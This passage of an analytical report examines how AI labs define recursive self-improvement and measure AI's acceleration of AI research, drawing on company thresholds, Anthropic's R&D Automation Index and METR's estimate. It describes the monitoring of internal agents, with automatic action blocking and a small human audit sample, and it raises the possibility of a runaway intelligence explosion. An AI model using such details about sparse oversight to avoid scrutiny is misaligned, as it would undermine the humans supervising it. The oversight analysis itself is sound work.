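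*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) sets a lower threshold. It counts a system as recursively self-improving when the system modifies itself, keeps the changes, and uses the revised version both for later tasks and for further modifications. Although this definition sounds close to Yudkowsky's program, the paper's examples include A-MEM, which organises notes on past interactions and revises the links between them, and methods in which a separate "teacher" makes the changes. Gong and colleagues would probably classify most of these as persistent adaptation. Both definitions describe systems that rewrite themselves, but a reader who applies one paper's definition of "recursive self-improvement" to the other's claims could be wrong about whether it has already happened.

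Genewein and colleagues focus on AI's contribution to AI research. They describe a loop in which AI speeds up this research, and the results let people run AI systems that are faster, more capable or more numerous, which speeds up research again. Here "self" refers to the loop as a whole, in which AI improves AI, so no single system has to work on itself. Their list of routes to superintelligence calls this one "recursive improvement", without the word "self".

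A loop this broad has no clear starting point. Genewein and colleagues say that AI is plausibly already creating better training data for the next generation of models, which would count as part of the loop. They expect the largest effects if AI research becomes fully automated, but a strong loop could show up earlier as a percentage growth rate that keeps rising. They expect friction to slow any real process eventually, but nobody knows when, so they recommend tracking the numbers.

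### The thresholds companies set

A company's threshold determines when the company must do something different. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In May, when it published a separate document on its legal obligations, OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach.

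The second version of the framework, from April 2025, sets both levels for self-improvement. A model reaches High if, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, it helps them as much as if each had a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. This level measures how much a model contributes to research, and a model can reach it while people remain in charge of all the work.

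OpenAI's Critical threshold requires recursive self-improvement, which the company equates with fully automated AI research. An agent that outperforms human research scientists would meet the threshold. So would completing a whole generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, if that pace lasted several months.

The second test can give its warning late. At five times the 2024 pace, waiting three months to see whether the speed lasts would allow as much progress as 15 months did in 2024. The first test could give an earlier warning, but it is harder to apply. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that AI already outperforms people at some narrow research tasks, so the framework needs a criterion for a "superhuman research-scientist" that differs in kind from beating people at such tasks. It also objects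 that OpenAI certifies the result itself. According to the GPT-5.5 system card, outside organisations tested the model's biological and cyber abilities but not its capacity for self-improvement.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets a lower threshold, "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. The threshold is met if AI has doubled the pace of progress and the faster pace has lasted. A single breakthrough that made one model unusually good wouldn't count, and neither would a doubling that came entirely from buying more chips.

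The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines two levels for AI's role in AI development. The first applies when people have used AI to accelerate AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. The second applies when AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same total cost. AI could reach the first level by speeding up research long before it could replace a whole team.

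| Threshold | What would trigger it | Which process it selects |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help equal to a very good engineer for every researcher | Research contribution |
| OpenAI, Critical (ability) | An agent better than human research scientists | Research without people, including successor design |
| OpenAI, Critical (speed) | Five times the 2024 pace for several months | Any of them |
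| Anthropic | Twice the earlier pace, lasting and caused by AI | Any of them |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Progress well above historical rates with AI's help | Any of them |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI able to do all the work of any AI research team | Research without people, including successor design |

None of these thresholds requires a program to understand or rewrite its own code. A self-rewriting system could reach the speed thresholds if it made progress fast enough, but so could a laboratory of human researchers with very good AI assistants.

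The speed thresholds measure how much AI speeds up progress rather than what it does, so a company doesn't have to decide whether an agent "really" did the research. But the company must measure progress, choose an earlier period to compare it with, and work out how much of the change AI caused. Each of these choices can affect whether the threshold is met.

A threshold based on full automation can also miss acceleration that happens while people still do part of the work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* makes this criticism, among others, of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's finding had relied on a survey of 16 employees, which METR also doubted because its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

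### Measuring who does the work

Economists usually measure how far machines have taken over a job by breaking it into tasks. The standard source for these tasks is O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs. It is little help with AI research because its task descriptions can be too broad. One task it lists for computer scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything they do.

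Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposed a more detailed list in June. It has more than 60 tasks in six categories, which follow the research cycle. One task is to watch a training run and catch problems as they arise. Where AI seemed likely to take over one part of a task much earlier than another, the researchers split the task in two. They then rated how far current AI had automated each one:

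| Level | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for example by looking something up |
| 2 | Assists with parts of the task, while a person does most of it |
| 3 | Collaborates by doing large chunks under close direction |
| 4 | Leads, doing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

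Anthropic used this scale for its R&D Automation Index, introduced on 17 September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company used internal records, including Slack messages. It found that Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none of the areas it measured had reached level 5.

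At level 5, AI would notice a problem, decide what to do about it, then develop, test and deploy a solution without any people. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic wants to use the index, which measures AI's contribution to research, to show how close the industry is to a model that builds its successor fully autonomously.

The rise from under 1% to 26% could reflect a gradual change, because a score with a cut-off can jump when the level beneath it moves only a little. Suppose each task has an exact level that Epoch's scale rounds down, and a quarter of the work was at 3.8 in February. If those tasks rose to 4.0 by August, the share that AI leads would go from 0% to 25%, although Claude had become only slightly more independent at each of them. The rise still shows that work crossed from close direction to supervision, but it doesn't measure how much better Claude became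 at research.

The ratings are also a matter of judgement. Epoch calls its own ratings quite subjective, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. A model may wrongly treat a confident account of a task as evidence that AI did most of it, or rate work that resembles its own too highly. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists the use of AI to judge AI-generated work among the difficulties that Anthropic acknowledges. If a rater overrates the work by the same amount every month, its ratings could still show the right trend. Replacing the rater with a newer model between measurements could create a trend by itself.

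Another difficulty is that the list describes how people do research now. Epoch notes that future systems might make progress in very different ways, which a list of human tasks would miss completely. Some tasks might also become unnecessary. For example, people write memos to tell their colleagues what they found, but AI agents may have better ways to share results. A company could then have a few tasks that AI never learned to do because it didn't need to.

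Anthropic also published figures on how people oversee the agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked each action before the agent could carry it out, and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and people looked at about 50 of the most serious.

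Engineers also review the agents' research directly, so people see more than 50 pieces of work a week. But these numbers show how far supervision can move from reading everything towards auditing a small sample. That is the difference between the first and second degrees of loop closure in the survey by Chen and colleagues. The phrase "a person supervises" could describe either.

### How Claude could lead a quarter of the work without doubling the pace

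In the month it published the index, Anthropic judged that it had not seen a sustained doubling of progress due to AI. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that AI had sped up progress by a factor of at least 1.5. This fits with the 26% because the index measures who does the work, while the threshold concerns how fast the models improve.

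AI can take part in most of the work of a research project and still make the project less than twice as fast. Suppose the shares in the index are shares of the time that research used to take. AI leads 26% of the work and makes it three times as fast. It collaborates on another 64%, which becomes one and a half times as fast, and the last 10% doesn't change. A 100-day project then takes about 61 days, so research is 1.6 times as fast. If the work that AI leads took no time, the project would still take about 53 days, a speed-up of 1.9.

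These speeds are invented, and higher ones would bring the total above 2. But the calculation leaves out time spent waiting for experiments, which could make the real speed-up much smaller. So a company can hand over a quarter of its research to AI, and use AI for nearly all the rest, without doubling its pace. Conversely, an AI that led only 5% of the work could more than double the pace if that 5% included finding a much better way to train models.

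### METR's estimate in November

A newer and more independent estimate appeared on 5 November. METR had examined data inside Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and had interviewed staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts the company's progress at roughly twice its earlier pace.

METR based its estimate partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate was about 2, and it thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3.

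The benchmark estimate is higher than the 1.7 in the system card for another model, Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Three of these had finished training between July and October. Thezvi points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The unreleased models make that argument hard to defend, but outsiders couldn't have included them.

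Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had reached its threshold, based on her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy. Whether it has depends on how strictly you read the requirement that AI caused the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, although it considered that share very uncertain.

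The estimate of 1.9 means the pace has risen by 0.9 of its original value. AI's 80% share of that rise is 0.72, so AI alone would have brought the pace to about 1.7 times the original. The same calculation with METR's overall figure of 2 gives 1.8. Both results fall slightly short if the threshold requires AI to double the pace by itself. If the pace only has to double with AI as the main cause, Anthropic has more or less reached the threshold. The uncertainty is much larger than the gap between these readings, because an overall figure of 2.25 would meet even the stricter reading, and that is well within METR's range.

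It is also unclear what counts as "sustained." The estimate of 1.9 covers about a year, but AI's contribution grew during that time, and some of the models that raised the estimate were only weeks or months old. A longer record would give a more reliable answer, but if the pace of progress has doubled, a company that waits six months will see a year's worth of progress at the old rate in the meantime.

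The choice of benchmark and baseline also matters. METR warned that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to the normal rate look like acceleration. But the estimate could soon be too low if AI takes over more of the research.

In informal Slack polls, researchers using the most capable internal model gave a much higher estimate, saying on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity isn't the company's. The two estimates are easier to reconcile than they look, because if labour counts for a third of research effort and nothing else changes, making it 12 times as productive raises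 total effort by a factor of about 2.3 (the cube root of 12).

Most of the speed-up still came from people using AI as an assistant. METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more, but Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's conclusion as saying that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. AI assistance counts as research contribution in the sense used throughout this report, and it had come close to a serious threshold although Claude was not fully autonomous in any area the index measured.

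### What outsiders can check

Anthropic's redactions covered most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Even people who saw that evidence disagreed or were unsure about how to interpret it. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. He also promises that Anthropic will report in the coming weeks on where it stands against its policy.

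His reason is real, but it gives a company more cause to hide evidence of acceleration when that evidence is stronger. METR also compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A precise threshold doesn't help outsiders much if they learn about it from a report that understates the acceleration.

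*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the existing evidence is not enough to forecast where automated research is heading. It also says that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

Doubling the pace of progress does not necessarily start a runaway. With a feedback factor of 0.5, AI would double a company's pace, enough to pass a twofold test, but the pace would stay there unless something else changed. A company with a factor of 1.1 would also pass the test, but its progress would go on to become much faster.

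To tell these cases apart, you need to know whether each improvement in AI adds more speed than the last, which Burtsev's recursive reproduction number is meant to measure. METR found that AI's contribution had been growing, which would happen at first in both cases. It saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months. But it said it wasn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of those obstacles had changed several times during the 11 weeks.
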